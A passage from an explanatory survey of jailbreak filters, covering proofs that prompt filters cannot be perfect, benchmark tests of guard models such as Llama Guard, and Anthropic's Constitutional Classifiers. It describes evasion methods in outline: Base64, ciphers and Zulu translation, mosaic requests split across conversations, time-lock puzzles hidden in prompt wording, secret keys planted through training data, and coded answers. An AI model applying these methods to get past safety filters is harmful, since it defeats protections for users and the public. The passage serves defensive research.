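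Such a system can pass on a warning, but the developer still has to act on it. In July, a researcher and collaborators from the institute's CERT division described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 December that, according to the researcher, a jailbreak still worked and the company wasn't answering emails about it.

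## Proofs about what a prompt filter cannot do, 2023 to 2026

Patches and bounties deal with one jailbreak at a time. Some researchers have proved that in certain settings no filter can stop every jailbreak.

### Predicting what a program will do

A guardrail's rules can restrict the text itself, such as by banning certain words, or its meaning, such as by banning explanations of how to commit tax fraud. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues called the first kind of rule syntactic and the second semantic, and argued that no filter can enforce semantic rules perfectly.

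Their first argument concerns language models that write computer programs. It uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about questions such as "Does this program ever delete a file?" No method can answer such a question correctly for every program if the answer depends only on what the program does, and is yes for some programs and no for others.

Suppose the pizzeria's model writes programs for a kitchen robot, and a filter should block any program that would put pineapple on a pizza. Somebody gets the model to write a program with two steps:

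1. Run a certain long calculation until it ends.
2. Put pineapple on a pizza.

This program breaks the rule only if the calculation ends. A filter that was right about every program of this kind could therefore determine whether any calculation ever ends, which Turing had proved impossible. Cohen's argument about viruses led to a similar limit.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that real models produce answers of limited length and real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. They thought it still mattered, because malware detection shows how hard it is to judge programs written to evade it.

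*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines the limit more exactly. If a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. Without such an algorithm, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that never passes a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones.

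A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may make them rarely. Some finite list of texts covers, say, 99.9% of what a model will ever produce. A filter could pass the permitted texts on that list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. There is no general method for drawing up such lists, but because they exist, the theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. Still, a low average error is only limited reassurance, because attackers don't send typical messages.

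Amer and colleagues also described a case where perfect enforcement is possible. If a monitor checks each of the robot's actions in advance and can stop it, the monitor only has to detect when the robot is about to put pineapple on a pizza, without predicting anything from the program's text. Vercel's second layer against React2Shell worked similarly, by blocking one forbidden step. But this doesn't help when the harm lies in what a person learns from an answer, because the forbidden step is then delivering the text, and the monitor has to judge what the text means.

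### Codes agreed between user and model

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* applies to short answers too. Suppose a customer tells the pizzeria's model to write "ham" instead of "pineapple". A filter that checks only the model's answers allows "Your ham pizza is on its way", but the customer knows the pizza has pineapple on it.

Glukhov and colleagues assumed that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that a coded answer is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it. If a rule permits some answers and forbids others, a user can pair them to make a code in which each permitted answer stands for a forbidden one. A filter without access to the user's code can't rule out that any given answer stands for a forbidden one, so it has to block everything or nothing.

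This conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption, under which a filter must treat an answer as forbidden if the user might have a suitable code. No pizzeria would stop mentioning ham just because a customer might have such a code. A user who wrote a list of pairs would also need to know the forbidden answers already, so they would learn nothing from the model.

Encryption avoids this problem because it works on any answer, including one the user has never seen. Glukhov and colleagues described how a user and a model could use a standard cryptographic method to agree on a secret key through messages that the filter can read. The models of 2023 made too many arithmetic mistakes to do this reliably, but a model that can run programs could use one to do the arithmetic. A filter could block the encrypted answer because it looks like gibberish, but it would also block some harmless data.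 A filter that also sees the user's request could notice the instruction to encrypt, and the researchers agreed that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

### A harmful whole from harmless parts

Suppose the owner allows pineapple in fruit salad but not on pizza. A customer places two orders that each follow the rules, first for a plain cheese pizza and then for a bowl of pineapple, and puts the two together at home.

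Glukhov and colleagues used the term "mosaic prompt" for a harmful request split into pieces that each look harmless. One of their examples was ransomware, a program that locks somebody's files until they pay. Many of its components have innocent uses, so a user could ask for each one in a separate conversation. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't determine what the user will build.

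Unlike the older trick of splitting a banned word into pieces and having the model join them, a mosaic attack never has the model write the forbidden answer. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) points out that the older trick gives an output filter a chance to catch the answer, because the model still writes it in the end.

Glukhov and colleagues described an extreme case of this idea, in which the filter permits only two answers, say "ham" and "olives". The user has the model work out a forbidden answer without showing it, convert it to zeros and ones, and reply "ham" if the first digit is 0 or "olives" if it is 1. Each new conversation gives the next digit. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 conversations, and the model would have to work out exactly the same answer every time. The requests would also look very odd, so the attack works only if the filter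 on the user's messages is weak.

Mosaic attacks also require the user to know how the parts fit together, a limit the researchers admitted. Any chatbot will print the letters of the alphabet, and every forbidden text consists of letters, but the letters help only someone who already knows the text. The danger depends on how much of the difficult work remains once the user has the parts.

Later researchers built tests around this limit. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), the attacker doesn't know the answer to the harmful task. A weak model divides the task into parts that look harmless, a strong model solves them, and the weak model combines the solutions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents, using tasks that a weak model without safety training can't complete alone. If an attack succeeds under these conditions, the strong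 model has contributed something the attacker lacked.

Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security instead of hoping for a better classifier. One of their proposals was an allowlist, under which an email assistant might accept only requests that fit approved templates, such as "Schedule a meeting with [person] on [date]". The developer could check every template in advance, but the assistant would be far less useful than an ordinary chatbot. They also recommended monitoring users and limiting which tools a model can use when it handles text from people the owner doesn't trust. Monitoring might link the separate orders for a cheese pizza and a bowl of pineapple, unless the customer placed them from two accounts.

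### A box that takes time to open

Even when a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Operators want guardrails to need much less computing power than the model behind them, since every message has to go through both. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this gap can be enough to let harmful prompts through.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. The puzzle hides a message that anybody can recover, but only after a set number of calculation steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using many computers at once doesn't help. The person who makes the puzzle can hide the message quickly.

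For a small example, start with 2 and square it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer after ten squarings is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut:

1. Subtract 1 from each factor and multiply the results: 6 × 10 = 60.
2. Divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 60 and keep the remainder, which is 4.
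3. Calculate 2^4 = 16.

With numbers this small, anyone can find the factors or notice that the results repeat. A real puzzle uses two prime numbers so large that, as far as is publicly known, an ordinary computer can't recover them from their product in a reasonable time. It can also require billions of squarings, while the shortcut still takes little computation.

A time-lock puzzle fixes the number of computing steps needed to solve it, but not how long those steps take. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle that he hoped would take 35 years to solve. Sophos (2019) reported that the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it with 3.5 years of computing. The proof about filters requires only that the model can run enough steps to solve the puzzle and the filter can't.

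### Hiding the box in a pizza order

A time-lock puzzle looks like a long random number, which a filter could block, so Ball and colleagues hid the puzzle in the wording of an innocent message.

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a simple program writes pizza orders by choosing between two equally likely phrases at each point.

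| Part of the order | Random digit 0 | Random digit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Hi, | Hello, |
| Request | can I have | could I get |
| Size | a large | a medium |
| Pizza | ham pizza? | olive pizza? |

The digits 0110 produce "Hi, could I get a medium ham pizza?" Anyone with the same table can turn that sentence back into 0110. Real words aren't all equally likely, so the researchers designed a method that carries unused randomness from one word to the next, which lets the reader recover every digit.

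The attack in the proof then goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and finds its solution by the shortcut.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the solution as the key.
3. The attacker uses the puzzle and the encrypted request as the "random" digits for writing an innocent-looking prompt.
4. The filter checks the prompt and passes it.
5. The model recovers the digits, does all the squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out.

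The filter doesn't have time to do the squarings, so it can't read the request. It can't recognise the prompt as suspicious either. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other from the same source. If a fast filter could tell this prompt from the others, someone could use it to learn about the contents of a time-lock puzzle without doing the squarings, and the puzzle would not be secure.

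The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If these puzzles are secure, then for some model there is a way to write harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. Such a filter could block the harmful prompts only by blocking innocent ones too. This holds even if the filter's developer could test the model with any prompts while building the filter.

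### What the theorem leaves possible

The proof uses an invented model that searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the model it was based on. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot does this unprompted, so a real user would have to ask the chatbot to decode the puzzle, and the filter could read that request. In the formal version of the theorem, the hidden request is also very short, and the model recognises it by checking it against a list of harmful requests.

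Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that attackers have often exploited weaknesses that first looked artificial, such as one that cost users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum more than $60 million in 2016. Cruder attacks on the same gap work in practice. Researchers inspired by the theorem got past the filters of several commercial chatbots without real cryptography, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported that encrypted prompts had also worked against Grok and Gemini.

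If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters limited to roughly a million steps. A filter that uses half as much computation as the model might be able to solve the puzzle. Quanta Magazine therefore overstated the result when it described the theorem as proof that any safety system with fewer computing resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

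The theorem doesn't rule out a filter as strong as the model either. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model, and who would make sure the filter itself was safe. These are reasonable objections, but a company might still pay for both if the alternative was a serious accident.

The theorem also applies only if prompts can vary enough to hide a puzzle. If customers can only pick one of 20 pizzas, each order carries fewer than five bits, whereas a realistic puzzle needs thousands. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a strict allowlist, which also blocks most attacks on web forms.

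Normalisation might also help, because a filter that rewrote each prompt in different words would scramble the hidden digits. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about such filters, but it requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key. It also requires a watermark, a hidden mark in a text, that survives the filter's changes. Researchers can't yet build watermarks that provably survive thorough rewriting, so the theorem doesn't yet rule out this defence.

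### Help from the model, and harm nobody can calculate

A stronger filter doesn't help if the model secretly cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues proved two more theorems for this case and another about filters that check answers. In this table, "efficient" means that the running time doesn't explode as the problem grows, so an efficient filter may be much slower than the model.

| Filter checks | Special condition | What has to be secure | Filters that fail |
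|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model searches for hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | Attacker and model share a secret key | Basic encryption | All efficient filters |
| Prompts | The model has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption | All efficient filters |
| Answers | Neither the model nor the filter can calculate which answers are harmful | Time-lock puzzles | All efficient filters |

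The two middle rows describe something like a back door. Glukhov and colleagues had suggested that an attacker might get a secret key into a model by publishing it where the developer will collect training data. As long as the encryption is secure, no efficient filter without the key can then tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones, even if it has far more computing power than the model.

For their result on answers, Ball and colleagues considered answers whose harm becomes clear only when somebody acts on them, since an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients. In the proof, a separate "harmfulness oracle" gives the correct verdict on every answer, but neither the filter nor the model can consult it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations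 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the oracle has to be separate because, if anyone could compute its verdicts, that computation would be a filter.

The researchers then hide a time-lock puzzle in an ordinary answer and define the answer as harmful if the puzzle contains something harmful. The puzzle can take so long to solve that even a filter more powerful than the model can't open it. The proof is sound, but the researchers invented both the model and the definition of harm. It has little bearing on an answer with instructions for a known poison, which a chemist could recognise, and more on long plans whose effects nobody can foresee.

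### The assumptions, and a first experiment

The proof that uses repeated squaring would fail if filters could factor large numbers quickly. Ball and colleagues note that quantum computers could do this. In May 2026, Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reported that quantum computers might threaten encryption based on factoring sooner than many scientists had predicted. It also reported that current ones are still too small and make too many errors.

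Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from a different problem, Learning With Errors, which they hope will resist quantum computers. Ball and colleagues haven't extended their proof to these puzzles, because it needs puzzles that look completely random. Assumptions that a calculation can't be sped up sometimes fail. *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work* broke an earlier one from the same branch of mathematics, but this theorem doesn't depend on it.

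The theorem also covers only filters outside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticizes such filters because they cannot detect what happens inside it. In the attack with the pizza order, the model has to decrypt the harmful request before carrying it out, so a detector that reads the model's internal calculations might find the request there. Glukhov and colleagues also left such detectors out of their study, but doubted that anyone could guarantee that they would be reliable.

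In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for signs of a limit in practice by putting several simple filters around a range of language models and letting each filter use more and more queries. The share of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and every kind of filter. This is weak evidence for a real limit, because the researchers used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. An answer that mentions a dangerous subject while refusing to help could count as harmful under such a test, and filtering by other criteria would then never bring the measured rate to zero.

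## Guard models tested on prompts they had not seen, 2025 and 2026

The proofs do not show how often a real filter fails. A guard model is a language model trained to serve as a guardrail, and how often it fails depends heavily on how closely the attacks resemble its training examples.

### A language model that answers one question

Meta's Llama Guard, introduced in 2023, set the pattern. Its developers took an ordinary Llama language model and trained it further on examples of safe and unsafe text, using a fixed list of kinds of harm. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, explain how a later version with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) checks a prompt:

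1. The software puts the prompt into a standard form. The form describes the task, marks where the conversation begins and ends, and finishes with an instruction to reply "safe" or "unsafe".
2. The model reads the form and calculates how likely each of about 128,000 words and word fragments is to come next.
3. The software takes the likeliest one, and blocks the prompt if it is "unsafe".

A guard model is therefore much like a chatbot that only answers one question. It can check a chatbot's answers in the same way. Because it starts with a general grasp of language, it has some chance of recognising "the fruit that makes a pizza Hawaiian", which a list of banned words would miss.

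Other developers have since released their own guard models, including Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian), NVIDIA (Nemotron Safety Guard), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard). Most versions have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, so running one alongside a large commercial chatbot adds little computation.

### From 91% to 34%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Most came from public collections, including several hundred of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues had gathered. Young's team wrote the other 145 for the study. Many of these had a professional pretext, such as a security test or a university thesis, and avoided openly harmful wording.

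| Guard model | Public prompts judged correctly | New prompts judged correctly | Harmless prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

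Qwen3Guard had the best overall score but also the largest drop, 57 percentage points. Young suggests that benchmark contamination may explain this. A benchmark is contaminated when its test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. The public jailbreaks had been online since 2022 and 2023, and a developer collecting attack examples would naturally have included them.

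This is plausible, but Young acknowledges that the results can't prove it. No guard model could have seen the new prompts, but they were also written in a different style from the public ones. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to write new prompts in the old style. If Qwen3Guard caught those about as well as the public ones, contamination would not be the main problem.

The two sets also had different mixtures of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless conversations, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, and a guard model that passes nearly everything does well on harmless conversations. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell by 26 points, but Young's totals imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so hardly any of the drop was a failure to generalise. Qwen3Guard did fail to generalise, catching about 90% of the harmful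 public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their scores drop on unseen prompts, and therefore suggests Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B for organisations that expect new kinds of attack. This seems like bad advice, because both models wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, and a model that flagged prompts at random would show no drop at all.

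The new prompts are also a rather unreliable test. With 145 of them, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is small next to a drop of 57. A bigger concern is whether a filter should have blocked them. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, another comes from a customer who wants a late refund because their grandmother has died, and one of the "research" prompts asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. The study counted nearly all the errors on its borderline cases as harmful prompts let through, but many operators would want their filter to pass some of these. The labellers agreed almost perfectly, which shows only that they applied the same standard.

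### When the guard answers the question

Young also found that two guard models sometimes replied to prompts as a chatbot would instead of classifying them. Nemotron Safety Guard did this for 13.6% of prompts and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for 11.1%. When asked to classify a request for an example of fake news, Granite Guardian wrote an article claiming that coffee makes people immortal.

Unlike a signature, a guard model can be distracted from its task by the attacker's text, because it receives that text in the same form as its own instructions. Young warns that the guard itself could become a source of harmful content, but operators normally have no reason to show its replies to users. The more likely problem is that the surrounding software searches the reply for "safe" or "unsafe" and finds neither. If the software then fails open, the prompt goes through.

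### Learning the collection instead of the attack

A classifier can also get a misleadingly high benchmark score without having seen any of the test questions. Suppose the pizzeria's owner trains a filter on forbidden orders that all came from one office, where everybody signs off with "Cheers", and on permitted orders from everywhere else. The filter may learn to block "Cheers", and it will still appear to work well if the owner tests it on more orders from the same sources.

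*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Its classifiers, which were not guard models, took the numbers that a language model computes internally while reading a prompt and added them up with learned weights, much as a naive Bayes filter adds up points for words.

Researchers usually test on prompts set aside from every dataset. Fomin compared this with setting aside one entire dataset, training on the rest, and repeating the process for each dataset. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

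| Test, with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompts set aside from every dataset | 0.996 | 4 |
| Whole datasets set aside | 0.912 | 88 |

The error rate was therefore about 22 times as high on unfamiliar datasets. Three other underlying models showed drops of similar size or larger.

Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. But this shortcut may not be the whole explanation. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC hardly changed, and seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

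The results were also unpredictable in ways an average doesn't show. When whole datasets were held out of training, the classifier caught 99% of the attacks in one dataset and 43% in another. The same method built on a small Qwen model instead of Llama caught none of the attacks in the first dataset. An operator can't tell from a benchmark score which of these results to expect on their own traffic.

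Fomin also ran two of Meta's guardrails on the collection. The table includes indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other document for a model to read and obey.

| Prompts flagged | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin's classifier, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 27.4% | 37.3% | 53.1% |
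| Harmless prompts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard was excellent at the task it was trained for and poor at the others. The comparison somewhat favours Fomin's classifier because it was trained on other datasets of jailbreaks and injections. The classifier still missed about four in ten jailbreaks, even though none were designed to evade it.

### Decoding before judging

Obfuscation is a particularly clear case of a message outside the training data, since Llama Guard learned mostly from harmful requests in plain English.

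Yang and colleagues rewrote each of 1,879 harmful requests using ten known jailbreak methods. Llama Guard caught 81.64% of the original requests but only 57.48% of the rewritten ones. For OpenAI's moderation service, the rate fell from 76.64% to 39.19%.

Results for the encoded requests were much worse than the averages. Llama Guard caught 2.55% of those in Base64 and 4.84% of those in a letter-shifting cipher. It caught 32.73% of the requests in Zulu.

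Their remedy, DecipherGuard, first runs the prompt through a normaliser, which tries to decode it as Base64. If that fails, the normaliser checks whether the prompt is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. If neither works, it tries every possible letter shift and keeps the version that looks like English. It would turn the pizzeria's "qjofbqqmf" back into "pineapple" before the order reached the guard model, which is retrained on examples of the ten jailbreak methods.

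| Guardrail | Rewritten requests caught |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With retraining | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

False positives on 2,000 plain English prompts rose from 0.13% to 1.12%. This is a good trade-off for most operators. Decoding helped without retraining, so it can be added to almost any filter.

However, the researchers wrote the decoder for the same three disguises used in the test. A backwards "pineapple" would still get past it. The decoder also removes only one layer of encoding, the same weakness that Vercel had to repair during its React2Shell bounty. The data used to retrain the model included all ten jailbreak methods from the test, sometimes applied to the same requests. Yang and colleagues say they don't know how well DecipherGuard would handle new or adaptive disguises, or how often it would block harmless text that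 is encoded or in another language.

Detectors can score very well when they are tested on the same kinds of disguise they were trained on. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, trained three small detectors on artificial sentences, some of which a program had disguised with lookalike letters, invisible characters and emoji. All three sorted new sentences from the same program with over 99% accuracy. In one detector's internal representations, however, a few disguised sentences lay very close to ordinary ones. The researchers took this as a sign of fragility but didn't try to exploit it.

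### Getting past the filter is only half the job

Yang and colleagues tested only the filter, so their results don't show how many of the missed prompts would have got a harmful answer from a chatbot.

In November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open models with no guardrail in front of them (*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, 2026). Another language model judged the answers. It rated 62.3% of the answers to disguised requests as at least partly harmful, the highest rate among five kinds of attack, but only 7.1% as fully harmful. Most of the attacks counted as successful therefore got incomplete or heavily qualified help.

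Even these figures may be too high. Nobody had checked the judge properly against human ratings, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. In the same study, an earlier rule-based judge, which looked for standard refusal phrases, put the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B at 40.8%, the highest of the seven models. The newer judge put it at 18.4%. The earlier judge recognised "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, so it counted dozens of refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

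Niloy and Rahaman mostly tested the models' own refusals. They also tried four simple defences on two of the models, but with only 20 prompts each and the faulty judge. A list of banned patterns cut successful attacks by roughly a third to a half. Reminding the models to refuse harmful requests worked better, although it isn't a filter. Niloy and Rahaman didn't check how many harmless requests the reminder made the models refuse.

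### Updating the guard after each surprise

Developers of guard models can't list in advance every way a prompt might be disguised, but they could try to flag prompts that look unfamiliar. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail built on this idea.

They first tested Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% in plain English, 50% when a role-play template had the model join up pieces of the request, 20% when CodeChameleon presented the request as a coding task, and 12% in Base64. Xin and colleagues had found almost the reverse for CodeChameleon, with only about a fifth of attempts getting past Llama Guard. The studies used different requests, and Xin and colleagues' figure also included a check on the model's answer. Still, the difference is a good reason not to rely on one study's figure for any guard model.

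AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It measures how far the model's internal representation of each prompt lies from those of its ordinary training prompts, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the distance is greater than for 99% of the training prompts. It flagged 992 of 1,050 jailbreaks. The researchers then updated the classifier with some of these jailbreaks, one prompt at a time, and tested it on others of the same kind.

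AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best detection rate after two updates, although the slowest case took 38. Llama Guard, updated the same way, typically needed four. In a further test, one copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten kinds of jailbreak in turn and then caught every test example. On ordinary prompts, its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed at about 85% after the updates.

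These results agree with those of Peng and colleagues, who also needed very few examples to teach a guard model a known jailbreak. But the updates used only real jailbreaks. In practice, an unfamiliar prompt might come from a Zulu speaker writing in their own language. Sommer and Paxson had described the same problem in network traffic, where unusual activity is not necessarily harmful.

In the study, AdaptiveGuard also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary test prompts as unfamiliar. At that rate, it would flag about 35,000 prompts in a million that were nearly all harmless. If it learned from all of them as attacks, it would gradually learn to block its own users, and an attacker could speed this up by sending odd but harmless messages. Someone would have to check the flagged prompts first, which takes away much of the benefit of an automatic update.

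### Attackers who respond

All of these tests used attacks that did not adapt to the filter. Filters do worse when attackers design prompts to evade them. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past six guardrail systems, including products from Microsoft and Meta. In some cases every attempt succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025. Fomin reports that they used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and argued that tests with fixed attacks overstate a defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had got the same result with thirteen image defences five years earlier. These results don't prove that every guardrail will fail this way. Some developers arrange adaptive attacks on their own guardrails, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers.

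### A defence that reports holding up

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results, including against some adaptive attacks. Its guardrail uses a language model, usually the same one it protects, to grade each prompt. The grading model needs no special training, only instructions with some graded examples.

SelfGrader has the model grade each prompt from 0 to 9 for harmfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. For each scale, it averages all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives them, instead of using only the grade the model would write. For a disguised pineapple order, the model might give a harmfulness grade of 8 a probability of 60% and a grade of 6 a probability of 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2. If the average harmlessness grade is 3, SelfGrader reverses it to 9 − 3 = 6. The final score is the mean of 7.2 and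 6, or 6.6, which is above the midpoint of 4.5, so SelfGrader blocks the order.

Without the second question, the average false positive rate in the tests rose from about 2% to 29%. The graded examples matter even more, because without them 70% of attack prompts got through instead of 2.5%.

| Test | SelfGrader | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts passed, six attacks on Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 70.1% |
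| Attack prompts passed, six attacks on Vicuna 13B | 18.5% | 74.9% |
| Attack prompts passed, three adaptive attacks on Llama 3 8B | 8.3% | 61.0% |
| Difficult harmless prompts blocked, Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 5.4% |

SelfGrader did far better than Llama Guard, with a similar rate of false positives on difficult prompts. It was weaker on Vicuna, where 55% of the jailbreaks written by ordinary users got past it, probably because Vicuna, an older model, was doing the grading.

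The three adaptive attacks in the table are programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to results. They are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, and one got 20% of its prompts past SelfGrader. But other researchers had written these programs as general tools before SelfGrader existed. Nobody had followed the recommendation of Tramèr and colleagues by studying how SelfGrader grades prompts and building an attack around that.

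Zhang and colleagues ran one search aimed at the guard itself, looking for extra text that would make the model answer "0". When they added this text to 1,000 known jailbreaks, none passed, whereas 1.3% had passed without it.

This is probably because the search tried to lower both grades, which has opposite effects on the final score. A grade of 0 means that the prompt is completely safe on the question about harmfulness, but extremely dangerous on the question about harmlessness. Text that pushed both grades to 0 would produce a final score of (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5, the midpoint, however harmful the prompt was. A fair test would look for text that lowers the combined score. SelfGrader might survive that too, but Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the random image detector also failed until they replaced its objective.

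Zhang and colleagues warn that future attackers may try to manipulate the grading instructions or the probabilities of the grades. They recommend monitoring and human review wherever a mistake could be serious.

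## Classifiers built to resist universal jailbreaks, and the Fable 5 suspension, 2025 and 2026

Guard models tend to miss attacks that look unlike their training examples, and they do even worse against attackers who adapt. In January 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a design aimed at both problems. Its researchers generated a wide range of training examples, then paid people to attack the resulting guard models.

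In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks that would help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rather than every jailbreak. Someone without scientific training would need a detailed, correct answer to every question in a long series, because they couldn't spot mistakes. A filter can therefore still stop them if it lets an occasional answer through, much as a spam filter can put a spammer out of business while missing some spam.

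### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. The rules about chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turned such rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote questions covering every category, permitted and forbidden, and answered them.
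2. Programs varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model with descriptions of known jailbreaks invented new attacks, including long conversations.
4. The researchers trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers, adding a pool of harmless messages to limit false positives.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones. Perspective treated words about religion or gender as toxic because they appeared mostly in toxic comments in its training data. Similarly, a classifier trained on chemistry only through questions about weapons could flag harmless chemistry questions. Rules are also quick to change. If the pizzeria's owner decides to allow pineapple in fruit salad, they can edit one rule, generate new examples and retrain the filter.

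After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate reaches a threshold. The prompt classifier also learned to block requests for encoded answers, which the answer classifier could miss.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and usage logs suggest they spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six in about the same detail as the unprotected model.

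The classifier had flagged the answers in one reported jailbreak that seemed to succeed at first, but a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user.

The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computing. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The thousands of hours of attacks were on the prototype, while these moderate increases in refusals and computing were measured on the later version, though people sometimes quote the results as if they described one system.

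### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that attackers later used to get past a version of the design with the same pair of classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and has the model put them together.

In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, like the customer who told the pizzeria's model to write "ham" instead of "pineapple".

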